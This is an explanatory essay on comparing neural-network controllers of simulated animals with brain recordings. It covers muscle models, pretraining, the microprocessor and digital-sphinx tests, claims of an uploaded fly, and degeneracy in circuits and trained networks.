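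The motor cortex raises a similar difficulty. In 2024 the Ölveczky Lab reported that rats needed it for sequences of movements guided by cues, but not for a single sequence they had practised on its own until it was automatic. Both regions could still contain an inverse model, since brains may compute the same thing in several places. But the recordings can't establish that the computation in these regions drives movement, and the lesions suggest that some movements don't depend on it.

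### Monkeys and muscles

Another weakness of the virtual rat is that it uses torque motors, whereas real brains control muscles. Almani and colleagues say it is unclear how much muscular detail a model needs to reproduce the main features of neural activity. Later studies of primates have begun to answer this question.

In *Closed-loop imitation learning reveals muscle-centric and latent-goal codes*, Marin Vargas, Chiappa and colleagues trained a controller by imitation to shape a simulated primate hand for grasping. The hand has 39 muscles, according to a workshop abstract of the work, *Imitation learning of dexterous hand control uncovers muscle-level representations in primate sensorimotor cortex* (2025). The abstract also reports that the network's internal activity explained the activity of single neurons in the motor cortex and in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and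 body position. A controller that drove muscles matched cortical activity more closely than one that drove joints, even when the joint controller followed the recorded movement more accurately.

This result complicates the finding from the rats that controllers that imitate more accurately also match brain recordings better. That may hold among controllers for the same kind of body, but accuracy alone is a poor guide to the match when the bodies differ. The result also suggests that a simulated rat with muscles could match the recordings better than the present one, though nobody has yet shown this.

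The controller built by Marin Vargas and colleagues, like the rat's, has a latent vector. They also estimated this vector from the activity of only tens of neurons in the motor cortex and used the estimates to drive the simulated hand. The motor cortex therefore carries enough information about the intended movement to replace that part of the controller's input. It is less certain that the cortex stores this information in the same form, because the translation from neural activity to the latent vector could have changed the form.

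Almani and colleagues built a related framework, MuSim, in which a recurrent network drives a simulated macaque arm through the cycling movements that monkeys had performed in experiments. Its activity correlated strongly with recorded neurons, and it predicted neural activity in conditions left out of the training. Part of this success came from extra training terms, which the researchers chose to make the network more like a brain. These favour low activity, small input and output weights, and simple dynamics. A further term ties some of the units directly to recordings by penalising

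Σᵢ (hᵢ − nᵢ)²,

where hᵢ is the activity of a unit and nᵢ the firing rate of the neuron assigned to it, summed over time and conditions.

Those units were trained to match their neurons, so a close fit between them is not evidence for the model. Accurate predictions for new movements are better evidence. But if a network needs these extra terms before it resembles the cortex, a realistic arm and a task aren't enough to produce brain-like activity. The rat controllers provide clearer evidence because their training never used the neural recordings.

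### One ranking for single reaches, another for double

*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* (Bu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether earlier experience makes a controller more like a brain. A monkey that comes to a laboratory already knows how to reach, but most models learn the laboratory task from scratch. The team trained a network of 100 units to move a flat, two-jointed arm with six muscles between many pairs of points, along ideal smooth paths instead of recorded ones. They compared it with networks trained directly on the tasks monkeys had performed.

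They used two measures of similarity. Canonical correlation analysis compared the first ten principal components of each network with those of the monkeys' motor areas. Dynamical similarity analysis instead compares how activity changes over time. It fits a rule of the form xₜ₊₁ ≈ Kxₜ to each system and computes

d = ‖K₁ − QK₂Qᵀ‖ / (‖K₁‖ + ‖K₂‖),

where Q is the rotation or reflection that brings the two rules closest together. A distance of 0 means that the fitted rules are the same apart from this alignment.

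In the centre-out task, monkeys reached from a central point to one of eight targets. All the networks matched the monkeys well along the first three directions found by the correlation analysis, and differed only from the fourth onwards. Bu and colleagues suggest that the leading directions mostly reflect the basic demands of the task. Comparing only those directions would have made all the networks seem equally good models. Over all ten directions, the pretrained networks matched the monkeys more closely than the others did, and the distances between the fitted rules gave the same result. The pretrained networks were also closer when monkeys reached for a series of targets that appeared one at a time.

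The ranking reversed when two targets appeared together and the monkey had to reach for one and then the other.

| Task | Pretrained on single reaches | Trained from scratch on the task |
|---|---|---|
| One reach from the centre | 0.032 to 0.052 | 0.076 on average |
| Two reaches planned together | 0.067 to 0.100 | 0.025 to 0.049 |

The numbers are dynamical distances, so lower is better. Bu and colleagues infer that monkeys plan a double reach as a single unit rather than joining two separate movements. This is plausible, but the way the networks were trained may offer a simpler explanation. When the team adapted the pretrained networks to the new task, they froze the recurrent connections and trained only the part that processes instructions. This may have forced networks trained on single reaches to produce double reaches in an awkward way. Freezing can't fully explain the result, because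 the team did the same for the series of single targets, where pretraining helped. Repeating the double-reach test with the recurrent connections free to change would show how much freezing matters.

The amount of data also varies between tasks. The centre-out results come from five recording sessions in each of two monkeys, with about 60 neurons per session in one and 41 in the other. The results for the series of single targets come from one session with 61 neurons. The paper attributes the good scores of its "dense" networks to denser recurrent connections, but "dense" refers to the number of points in the training grid (25, against 15 and 8). The evidence therefore suggests that more varied practice helps, but provides little evidence about the effect of wiring.

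For the virtual rat, the reversal is a reason to value the breadth of the recordings, because a match across many behaviours is harder to achieve than a match in one laboratory task. It is also a reason not to extend the result to behaviour the rats never showed, such as handling objects or performing a trained sequence.

### Features that many networks share

Some comparisons look for a known feature of brain activity in a network instead of calculating an overall score. Chen and colleagues did this with their robot arm. In monkeys, activity during the preparation of a reach varies along directions nearly at right angles to those used during the movement, which may explain why preparing to move doesn't move the arm. The robot's network also separated the two periods, although it wasn't trained on neural data. The main direction of its activity in the first 1.2 seconds was close to 90° from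 the main direction afterwards.

Such an angle could easily arise by chance in a network of 512 units. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.044 for n = 512, so about two thirds of random pairs would lie within 2.5° of a right angle. Real activity occupies far fewer dimensions, but even in 30 dimensions about two thirds of pairs would lie within about 10° of a right angle. The variance is better evidence of separation. More than half of the variance during movement lay outside the space used for preparation, and vice versa. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two spaces are largely separate but partly overlap.

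Rotating activity is just as hard to interpret. It appears in the motor cortex of monkeys and in the controllers of the rodent trained on tasks, Chen and colleagues' robot arm and Bu and colleagues' simulated arm, which differ in body, size and training method. Chen and colleagues report that primate recordings confirm a more specific prediction, that the rotation moves the arm sideways to correct its course. This is a better test of whether robot and monkey use rotation for the same purpose, because the prediction could be wrong even if both show rotation.

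Two networks can get a perfect similarity score even though they produce their activity in different ways. For example, the activity of both might move around a circle by 10° at each time step while an animal walks. The first network generates this rhythm itself, by the rule xₜ₊₁ = Rxₜ, where R is a rotation by 10°. The second has no memory and copies a signal with the same cycle from sensors in the legs. Their recordings are identical, so canonical correlation analysis gives 1, and dynamical similarity analysis fits the same rule R to both and gives a distance of 0. No other score computed from the same recordings could distinguish them either. An experimenter could tell them apart by holding the legs still, because the first network's activity would keep rotating and the second's would stop.

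## Testing the methods on systems whose workings are known

Two networks with different mechanisms can produce identical recordings, so a clear pattern or a high score is hard to interpret alone. It also matters how often a method gives such results when it shouldn't. Doctors check a new blood test on people they already know to be ill or healthy. Researchers can likewise apply a method of analysis to a system whose workings they know, to see whether it recovers them, or to a system with nothing relevant to find, to see whether it gives a positive result anyway.

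Two studies described earlier included small tests of this kind. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in language models, and Li and colleagues compared trained networks with a randomised one that produced the same actions. Other researchers have made such a test the main purpose of a study.

### A microprocessor as a model organism

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) analysed a computer chip as if it were a brain. The chip, the MOS 6502, ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran an Atari games console. Another team had photographed its circuits and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on this map gives the state of every transistor at every moment, so researchers can inspect the chip as fully as they can a virtual animal.

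Engineers also know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts needed to carry it out, such as the registers that hold numbers and the unit that adds them. Then it fetches the next instruction. Jonas and Kording tested whether neuroscientists' methods would lead to this description.

The chip's "behaviours" were three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow to play them for long, so Jonas and Kording studied the chip while it started each game. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 kept all three games from starting. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not others.

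No transistor in the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, although a neuroscientist who found cells with similar effects in a brain might call some of them Donkey Kong neurons. Each transistor belongs to a simple, general circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and disabling the transistor stops any game that needs that circuit to start.

The other analyses also found real patterns that explained little. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five that Jonas and Kording give as examples have no direct role in setting brightness. Non-negative matrix factorisation, a relative of PCA, reduced the chip's activity to six components. Two followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. Both signals are important in the chip, but finding them doesn't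 reveal that the chip carries out a list of instructions.

A third method, Granger causality, tests whether the past of one signal helps predict another. It correctly detected the registers' influence on the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

The six-component result is the most relevant to virtual animals. In the fly controller, the first principal component of the latent vectors rises with walking speed. Like the finding about the chip's clock, this may be correct and still not explain how the controller works.

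The study doesn't show that every method would fail on a controller. Starting a game involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Researchers can isolate functions more easily in a virtual animal, for example by holding the body in one posture and changing one input. Jonas and Kording also didn't try overwriting activity or testing a proposed algorithm by swapping internal states.

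### The reply from the virtual rodent's makers

*Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* was partly a reply to Jonas and Kording's study, and its central question, "Can a neuroscientist understand a virtual rodent?", deliberately echoes their title. The paper calls the supposed failure of neuroscience methods on artificial systems "partly a misdirection" and argues that neuroscientists developed these methods to study sensation and action in real brains, often with particular kinds of architecture in mind. A method that suits graded activity spread over many units might work well on a trained network and badly on a chip made of on-off switches.

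The rodent's makers also checked their findings against what the core and the policy were trained to do, and the two agreed. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the chip's because the known answer was only one broad purpose for each of two modules. The equivalent for the chip would be telling the registers from the decoder. Jonas and Kording's methods had some success at that level too, since they identified several true influences between the chip's parts. Neither set of analyses recovered a procedure that a person could follow step by step.

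The researchers also knew the answer in advance, and the modules differ in their inputs as well as their training. The core receives the body's sensory signals only after another network has encoded them, while the policy also receives them directly. Some of the difference in activity may therefore come from how the modules are connected. To find out how much, researchers could run the same analyses on an untrained copy of the network while feeding it the sensory signals recorded from the trained rodent.

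### Can a comparison pick out the right network?

The methods for comparing controllers with brains also need testing, but nobody knows which model of a real brain is correct. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) therefore replaced the brain with an artificial network in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They used each of six image-recognition networks with different designs as the "brain" in turn, and checked which of the six matched it best. The correct candidate had the same design as the "brain" and usually differed only in the random numbers from which its training had started.

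The conditions were much better than in animal experiments. The recordings contained no noise, and the correct design was always among the candidates. Han and colleagues usually recorded 3,000 units in each layer, far more than the few hundred neurons they consider typical of studies of the visual system.

The first of the two methods they tested, linear regression, predicts each unit in the target from a weighted sum of the candidate's units. It chose the correct design for most layers, but in three of the six networks it chose a wrong one for several layers. For example, ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, sometimes looked most like CORnet-S, which does. A neuroscientist studying ResNet18 as if it were a brain would have wrongly concluded from this result that it was recurrent.

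The second method was CKA, the similarity index used on the virtual rodent. It gave the correct design the highest score for the targets tested, although some other designs scored nearly as high. The gap was clearer when Han and colleagues included every unit in the target.

To measure how clearly a method separates the right answer from the wrong ones, they used the index

(a − b) / (a + b),

where a is the score of the correct design and b the average score of the others. If the correct design scores 0.8 and the others average 0.7, the index is only 0.07, although both scores look impressive. If the others average 0.4, it rises to 0.33. The index was higher for realistic images than for pictures of texture and noise. Han and colleagues attribute this to the type of image, but there were only 135 texture and noise pictures and at least 3,000 images in every other set, so the amount of data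 may also have contributed.

No candidate is likely to match a brain in every detail, so they then asked whether the methods could at least identify the right family. They compared 12 convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, with 14 vision transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from distant parts of the image. No candidate had exactly the same design as the target. The two families' scores overlapped so much that the apparent winner could depend on which members of each family a researcher tested.

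Han and colleagues also found that the convolutional network AlexNet predicted recordings from monkeys' visual areas about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. Its score might therefore be no higher even if those areas worked exactly like AlexNet.

Aldarondo and colleagues used close relatives of both methods to compare their controllers with rats, and several architectures matched the neurons about equally well. The results from Han and colleagues suggest that this could happen even if one of those architectures were right and the others wrong. They are less informative about the rat study's main comparison, which was between networks with different functions, such as inverse and forward models. They also come from still images and networks without bodies.

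A direct test would use a virtual rat in place of the real ones. Researchers could record some of the units in an inverse model, treat them as neurons, and check whether another inverse model matches them better than a forward model does in the comparison. They could then repeat the test with a forward model as the "brain".

### A simulated fish with a known circuit

A more recent test, in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026), does include a body. It used simZFish, a simulated zebrafish larva that swims and turns in response to moving stripes, as real larvae do. Its makers based the neural circuit on experimental findings and specified every connection, so the correct wiring is available for comparison.

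The researchers recorded the activity of 36 units every millisecond for a total of 400 seconds while the fish saw four patterns of moving stripes. They used three patterns to develop and test models that predict this activity, and kept the fourth for a final test. To find the best predictor, they ran an automated search in which a language model wrote and revised the code of hundreds of candidate models.

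The winning model was very accurate on new recordings with the three familiar patterns, with errors almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods. It did much worse on the fourth pattern.

Lueckmann and colleagues then compared the model's wiring with the fish's. For both, they calculated how a tiny change in each unit would alter every other unit a moment later. In the fish, an early layer of visual neurons drives a later layer whose units don't connect to one another. The model largely missed the links between the two layers and relied on connections within the later layer that the fish doesn't have.

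In a second search, the researchers supplied a list of which connections exist, but not their strengths or signs (whether they excite or inhibit). The best model from this search recovered both and did much better on the fourth pattern. Its error in connectivity was more than 30 times smaller than the first model's. Part of this improvement came from the list, which ruled out the first model's false connections, but the search had to find the strengths and signs itself.

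The correct circuit can also lose the comparison if researchers leave out one of its inputs. Units in the early layer follow the rule

hₜ = (1 − α)hₜ₋₁ + α·rₜ,

where rₜ is the response to the current visual input and α is 0.01 when the fish isn't swimming. Without visual input, r is close to zero. After the 256 steps of a forecast, the activity has fallen to 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, of its starting value. In the actual fish, the stripes keep moving and the activity continues. Lueckmann and colleagues found that the true circuit without its visual input predicted the activity worse than a simple forecast that nothing would change.

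Full access to a virtual animal already provides its wiring, so the fish is more informative about comparisons with real brains. It shows that a model can predict neural activity very well during familiar behaviour and still have the wrong mechanism, so predictions for new conditions are a stronger test. It also shows that a poor score doesn't rule out a mechanism if the model lacks some of the animal's inputs, as the imitation-trained rat controller lacks sight and smell. But these results come from one small, fully recorded circuit, and larger or noisier systems may behave differently.

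### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

Researchers can also build a deliberately wrong model and see how convincing it looks. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) connected a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated fruit fly body, then trained the combination to walk. This warning about convincing but wrong models comes from people who build imitation-trained controllers themselves, as Brunton and Abe also helped to create MIMIC-MJX.

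The nervous system belongs to *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons. Brunton and colleagues divide them into 82 sensory neurons, 80 interneurons and 140 motor neurons. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses in the worm's connectome, and its sign from the chemical the sending neuron releases. They didn't train any of these values.

The combined system works in four steps:

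1. The fly's body provides 148 sensory signals, which describe the angles of its legs and body and how they are changing.
2. A fixed set of random weights mixes these signals and passes them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. The mixing ignores what the neurons do in a worm, so one that normally detects chemicals may receive information about a fly's knee.
3. Activity spreads through the worm's connections to its motor neurons.
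4. An artificial network, the motor decoder, converts the activity of the motor neurons into 42 torques for the fly's six legs.

Brunton and colleagues used MIMIC-MJX to train only the decoder to reproduce the joint movements of real walking flies. The resulting system walked very realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between the legs. The worm's neurons were active in a regular rhythm because the stepping legs kept sending them rhythmic signals.

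Brunton and colleagues call their model "scientifically meaningless" because worms have no legs and the fly's brain is about 500 times larger than the worm's. They conclude that realistic behaviour doesn't show that a model is biologically realistic. The experiment supports this conclusion well, since one clear counterexample is enough.

What the worm's connectome contributes is less clear. The decoder only needs different states of the body to produce different patterns of activity in the worm's neurons, so that it can learn which torques suit each pattern. The neurons don't need to have any particular meaning. Engineers use the same idea in reservoir computing, where they feed signals into a fixed network, often a random one, and train only the part that reads its activity. Brunton and colleagues write that a randomly connected network could replace the worm's connectome "equally well".

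They don't report testing this. A reviewer for the journal eLife, which published the paper with its reviews in August 2026, asked them to replace the connectome with a random network, shuffle its connections or try another simple system. Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Their MIMIC-MJX fly walks without any connectome, so the worm's wiring is not needed to imitate a walking fly. But a random network could do worse than the worm's, for example if its activity died out or lost information about the legs.

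The missing control matters because the other two reviewers questioned whether the model is meaningless. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and flies walk rhythmically, so the decoder might be using a rhythm-producing circuit in the worm. Shuffling the connectome would help to test this. If the fly still walked just as well, the worm's particular wiring would probably not matter. One of these reviewers also suspected that behaviours without a rhythm, such as visual navigation, would be harder to produce with a worm's connectome.

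"Meaningless" is also too strong a word for the controller itself. The sphinx works, and researchers have full access to it, so they could explain how it moves the legs. They could silence a worm neuron and measure how the gait changes, and PCA would probably reveal a ring that follows the stride. Such findings could be true of the sphinx while revealing nothing about worms or flies. The experiment therefore undermines the inference that a controller works like an animal because it moves like one, but it doesn't show that imitation-trained controllers are impossible to explain. It also doesn't refute the evidence from the rat study, which compared the controller with neural recordings as well as with movement.

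### Claims of an uploaded fly

The sphinx was a response to a claim that had spread widely a few months earlier. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate while a picture of an active brain appeared beside it. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called it "a real uploaded animal" and credited it with "91% behavior accuracy". Neither this announcement nor the company's later technical account explains how that figure was measured.

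The technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. The team joined an existing model of the fly's brain, containing about 140,000 simplified neurons, to an existing simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, events such as contact with sugar activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and translates it into commands. For example, two types of neuron control steering and another controls forward speed. The team chose these translations partly by hand.

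Separate controllers, not the brain model, work out how to move the legs. They had learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon Systems describes the visual activity as "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does, and warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

Critics focused on this division of labour. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the brain model were replaced by a short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that even a random generator could appear to produce fly behaviour if the body's controllers are capable enough. Neither critic reports trying the replacement, but the argument is convincing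 for walking and grooming, since the controllers produce those movements. It is weaker for the choice between behaviours, in which the brain model has a role. Preserving Hope also acknowledges that the brain model had correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain stimuli before Eon gave it a body.

The sphinx supports the critics' general point but doesn't reproduce Eon's system. The brain model in Eon's fly selects commands for controllers that can already walk, whereas the sphinx's decoder learns to use signals that pass through the worm's neurons on their way to the legs.

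Similar demonstrations followed in September 2026, after researchers released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that programmers had used it to run the video games Doom and Super Mario 64. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind such projects and found that most projects with available code didn't show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained too heavily on one song. It couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

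In these cases, outsiders could find the weakness by examining the design. A weakness would be harder to find in a more plausible model. One of the sphinx's reviewers asked whether Brunton and colleagues could have told from the trained model that it was meaningful if they had used a fly's connectome and connected its senses correctly. They couldn't have judged this from the walking alone, because the sphinx walks realistically too.

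Carboncopies Foundation proposes comparing a model's internal activity with that of living flies, including when they aren't performing a task. Han and colleagues' results show that such comparisons can also favour the wrong model. To help detect this problem, researchers could compare both the plausible model and the sphinx with the same recordings from flies. If the sphinx's worm neurons matched the recordings just as well, the match would be no evidence that the plausible model works like a fly.

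## How many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour

Biologists use the term degeneracy when many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. It is common in biology, and a simulated fly that walks realistically with a worm's nervous system is an extreme case. How much degeneracy matters for virtual animals depends on how much the possible mechanisms differ and whether any measurement can tell them apart.

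### One movement, many forces

A flexor muscle bends a joint and an extensor muscle straightens it. If both have the same leverage, the joint responds to the difference between the flexor force f and the extensor force e. A net force of 2 can come from a flexor force of 3 and an extensor force of 1, or from 5 and 3. A camera records the same movement either way. This is the simplest case of Bernstein's degrees-of-freedom problem, with one equation, f − e = 2, and two unknowns.

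The difference becomes visible when something disturbs the joint, because muscles get stiffer as they pull harder. If stiffness is proportional to force, a joint with forces of 5 and 3 is twice as stiff as one with forces of 3 and 1, so a small knock moves it half as far. The extra stiffness takes more effort. Measured as f² + e², effort is 34 for forces of 5 and 3, 10 for 3 and 1, and only 4 if the flexor pulls alone with a force of 2. A controller trained with a penalty on effort will therefore tend to use the flexor alone, whereas an animal on slippery ground might well tense both muscles.

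Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the control signals they recover with MIMIC-MJX are "not uniquely determined by the kinematics" (the recorded movements). They narrowed the possibilities with a penalty on energy use, the compression in the latent vector and the body model. To narrow them further, they suggest using electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of muscles, and measurements of ground-reaction forces, which the floor exerts on the feet. Either could be added as a term in the imitation reward.

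These measurements would resolve different ambiguities. In the example, if EMG showed that the extensor was pulling with a force of 3, the flexor would have to be pulling with 5. In practice, EMG measures muscle activity, and converting that into force adds error. This ambiguity doesn't arise in the virtual rat, whose motors supply the net force directly. But a standing rat can also press its left and right feet outwards with equal force. Friction holds the feet still and the two forces cancel, so the posture looks the same although the torques in the legs have changed. Force sensors under each foot would detect the push.

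Zhang and colleagues changed the mass of the simulated rat's head, either during training or afterwards, and the tracking error stayed close to its usual level across the range they tested. A heavier head needs different torques, so we can't conclude from a low tracking error that the masses or the torques are right.

Wang-Chen and Ramdya expect knowledge of anatomy to help narrow down the possible mechanisms. They compare the problem to completing a drawing of a vase from part of its outline, which is easy if you assume that vases are symmetrical. For a virtual animal, known muscle attachments and neural connections can play the same role as the symmetry assumption. Such assumptions help only to the extent that they are correct, and not all vases are symmetrical.

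### One output, many networks

Neural networks have a similar ambiguity inside them. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. Each unit copies one input, and the output adds them:

h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, y = h₁ + h₂.

Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees and adjust the output to compensate:

g₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, g₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2, y = √2 · g₁.

The output is still x₁ + x₂ for every possible input, but g₁ now carries all of it. With inputs of 3 and 1, ablation gives these results:

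| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of the hidden units | 3 and 1 | 2.83 and −1.41 |
| Output of the intact network | 4 | 4 |
| Output without the first unit | 1 | 0 |
| Output without the second unit | 3 | 4 |

An experimenter would correctly conclude that the original network divides the computation between its units, while the rotated network has one essential unit and one useless one. The similarity index CKA still gives the two networks a perfect score, because rotation doesn't affect it.

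The results agree if the experimenter also rotates the intervention. Silencing g₁ is equivalent to subtracting the average activity of the original network's two units, 2, from each of them. This changes their activity from 3 and 1 to 1 and −1, and the output falls to zero. The networks therefore depend on the same pattern of activity but spread it over their units differently. Whether they have one mechanism or two depends on what counts as a part of a mechanism, which philosophers also dispute when they discuss models of the brain.

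Most trained controllers contain nonlinear units, which can't be rotated freely without changing the network's output. If the hidden units replaced negative values with zero, inputs of −3 and 1 would give an output of 1 in the original network and 0 in the rotated one. Nonlinear networks can still solve the same problem in different ways, and researchers have to build and compare many of them to find out how much they differ.

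### Twenty million stomach circuits

The classic study of this kind, *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004), concerns the lobster's stomach. A small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. The circuit appealed to the researchers because it has few neurons, known connections and a clear output.

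They simulated a simplified circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and three could have any of six, ranging from no connection to one that almost fixes the receiving neuron's voltage. The neurons also came in five, five and six versions, so that the results wouldn't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. The number of possible circuits is

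5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000,

and Prinz and colleagues simulated them all. About four million, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order.

They then applied a much stricter test. From recordings of 99 lobsters, they took 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, and kept only the circuits in which every feature lay within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. These circuits still included all 150 combinations of neuron versions and, for six of the seven synapses, every strength tested. One pair of circuits had very similar rhythms even though all the strengths shown for comparison differed by at least a factor of three.

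Most synapses still varied over the full range when the behaviour was defined even more narrowly. Prinz and colleagues chose a fast, a medium and a slow circuit, and for each one collected the circuits that matched it to within 10% on all 15 features. These groups had 534, 633 and 207 members.

Two things were tightly constrained. The speed of the rhythm depended largely on which version of the pacemaker neuron a circuit had. The synapse from the LP neuron to the PY neuron was almost always weak. It exceeded 3 nanosiemens, a unit of electrical conductance, in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, although the tests went up to 100. This synapse is also weak in real lobsters, so the full set of circuits matched the animal on a point that a single successful circuit couldn't have established.

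Some circuits that work in simulation may not occur in real lobsters. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models is adequate for finding out how real circuits are built. Prinz and colleagues themselves note that a real circuit must keep working under many chemical signals that alter its neurons, which would rule out some combinations. But they also cite measurements from living tissue showing that the membrane currents of the same identified neuron differ severalfold between animals.

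In 2026, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* described a new collection of simulated pyloric circuits with 15 parameters each. Their bursts all began and ended in the same order and with similar timing, yet seven of the parameters each varied across more than 94% of its permitted range. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has features, so many settings must produce the same output. Disturbing the circuit can expose the hidden differences. For example, injecting a pulse of current into an oscillating network shifts its timing, and the shifts reveal the strengths of connections between neurons.

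If rats are like lobsters in this respect, two rats may walk alike even though their circuits are tuned differently. In that case, there may be no single rat mechanism for a controller to match.

### What separately trained networks share

Researchers can train the same network from scratch a thousand times, though they can't raise the same rat twice. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks for *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They used every combination of four architectures, two activation functions (the nonlinear rule that each unit applies), three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starting points. The tasks were to remember three bits, to produce a sine wave of a requested frequency,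 and to add up one noisy signal while ignoring another.

How similar the networks looked depended on the method of comparison. Canonical correlation analysis, which compares the layout of activity, grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. By this measure, a trained network could score as closer to an untrained one than to a trained network with a different activation function. Such scores could therefore be misleading when used to compare a controller with a brain.

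The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. In the memory task, networks stored the eight possible combinations of three bits as eight stable fixed points, roughly at the corners of a cube, with unstable points between them that directed the activity from corner to corner. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the activity 100 times close to each fixed point and recorded where it went. The maps were very similar across architectures. But the method needed equal numbers of fixed points, so they discarded networks with an unusual number. The discarded networks, less than 10% of the population, may have been the ones that worked differently.

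*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to find solutions that ordinary training misses. After training one network, the researchers trained the next with a penalty on any activity they could predict linearly from the first network's activity, and then repeated the process. The new networks solved standard neuroscience tasks by storing information in constantly changing activity instead of at fixed points, where activity stays constant. A runner circling a track could similarly store a number by staying in one lane. Some of these networks did better than the usual ones in difficult conditions outside their training.

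The tasks therefore don't require fixed points. Networks develop them at least partly because ordinary training favours them, but the processes that shape a rat's brain may favour something else. This weakens the argument that a mechanism found in every trained network is probably in the animal too.

Even ordinary training doesn't always lead to one solution. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, though these fell into a handful of types. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to switch between rhythms also developed several internal structures. In most runs, the units that generated the slow theta rhythm were relatively independent. The paper recommends repeating the training many times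 to separate recurring features like this from accidents of a single run.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) investigated what makes solutions more or less alike. They trained 3,400 networks, usually 50 for each combination of task and settings, and stopped training once the networks reached similar accuracy. The tasks were storing bits, generating sine waves, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction.

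They measured differences at three levels. They compared activity over time using the dynamical distance that Bu and colleagues had used to compare simulated arms with monkeys. They compared weights after reordering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, so that differences in unit order wouldn't count. To test behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials or the delay between the pulses, and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

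| Change in training | Activity over time | Weights | Behaviour in longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty that simplifies the wiring | More alike | More alike | More alike |

A network with strong feature learning reshapes its internal activity to suit the task, while one with weak feature learning relies mostly on the random features it started with. Huang and colleagues suggest that strong feature learning also made the networks overfit their training data, which could be why their behaviour varied more in longer trials. They found that larger networks were more alike only when they held the strength of feature learning constant. Otherwise, larger networks tend to rely more on their random starting features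 and can become less alike.

Huang and colleagues compared separate networks, whereas Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit a single network and found more of them in larger networks. The two results are compatible, because larger networks could resemble one another more closely and still be harder to explain.

If these results hold for virtual animals, controllers that walk, rear and groom should have more consistent activity than controllers that only walk, but less consistent weights. This prediction needs testing, because none of the four tasks involves a body. The mouse arm would be a good place to start. According to Zhang and colleagues, its controller comes close to its final performance after about 10 million simulation steps, so researchers could train 65 mouse arm controllers in as many steps as one rat controller needs.

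### Recording only some of the neurons

Recordings from the brain may not be enough to identify which of many possible mechanisms it uses. Neuroscientists often train a network to reproduce recorded neural activity and then analyse the network in place of the brain. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach on simulated circuits whose mechanisms are known.

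Both of their main examples add up an input over time. Their activity z follows

τ · dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu,

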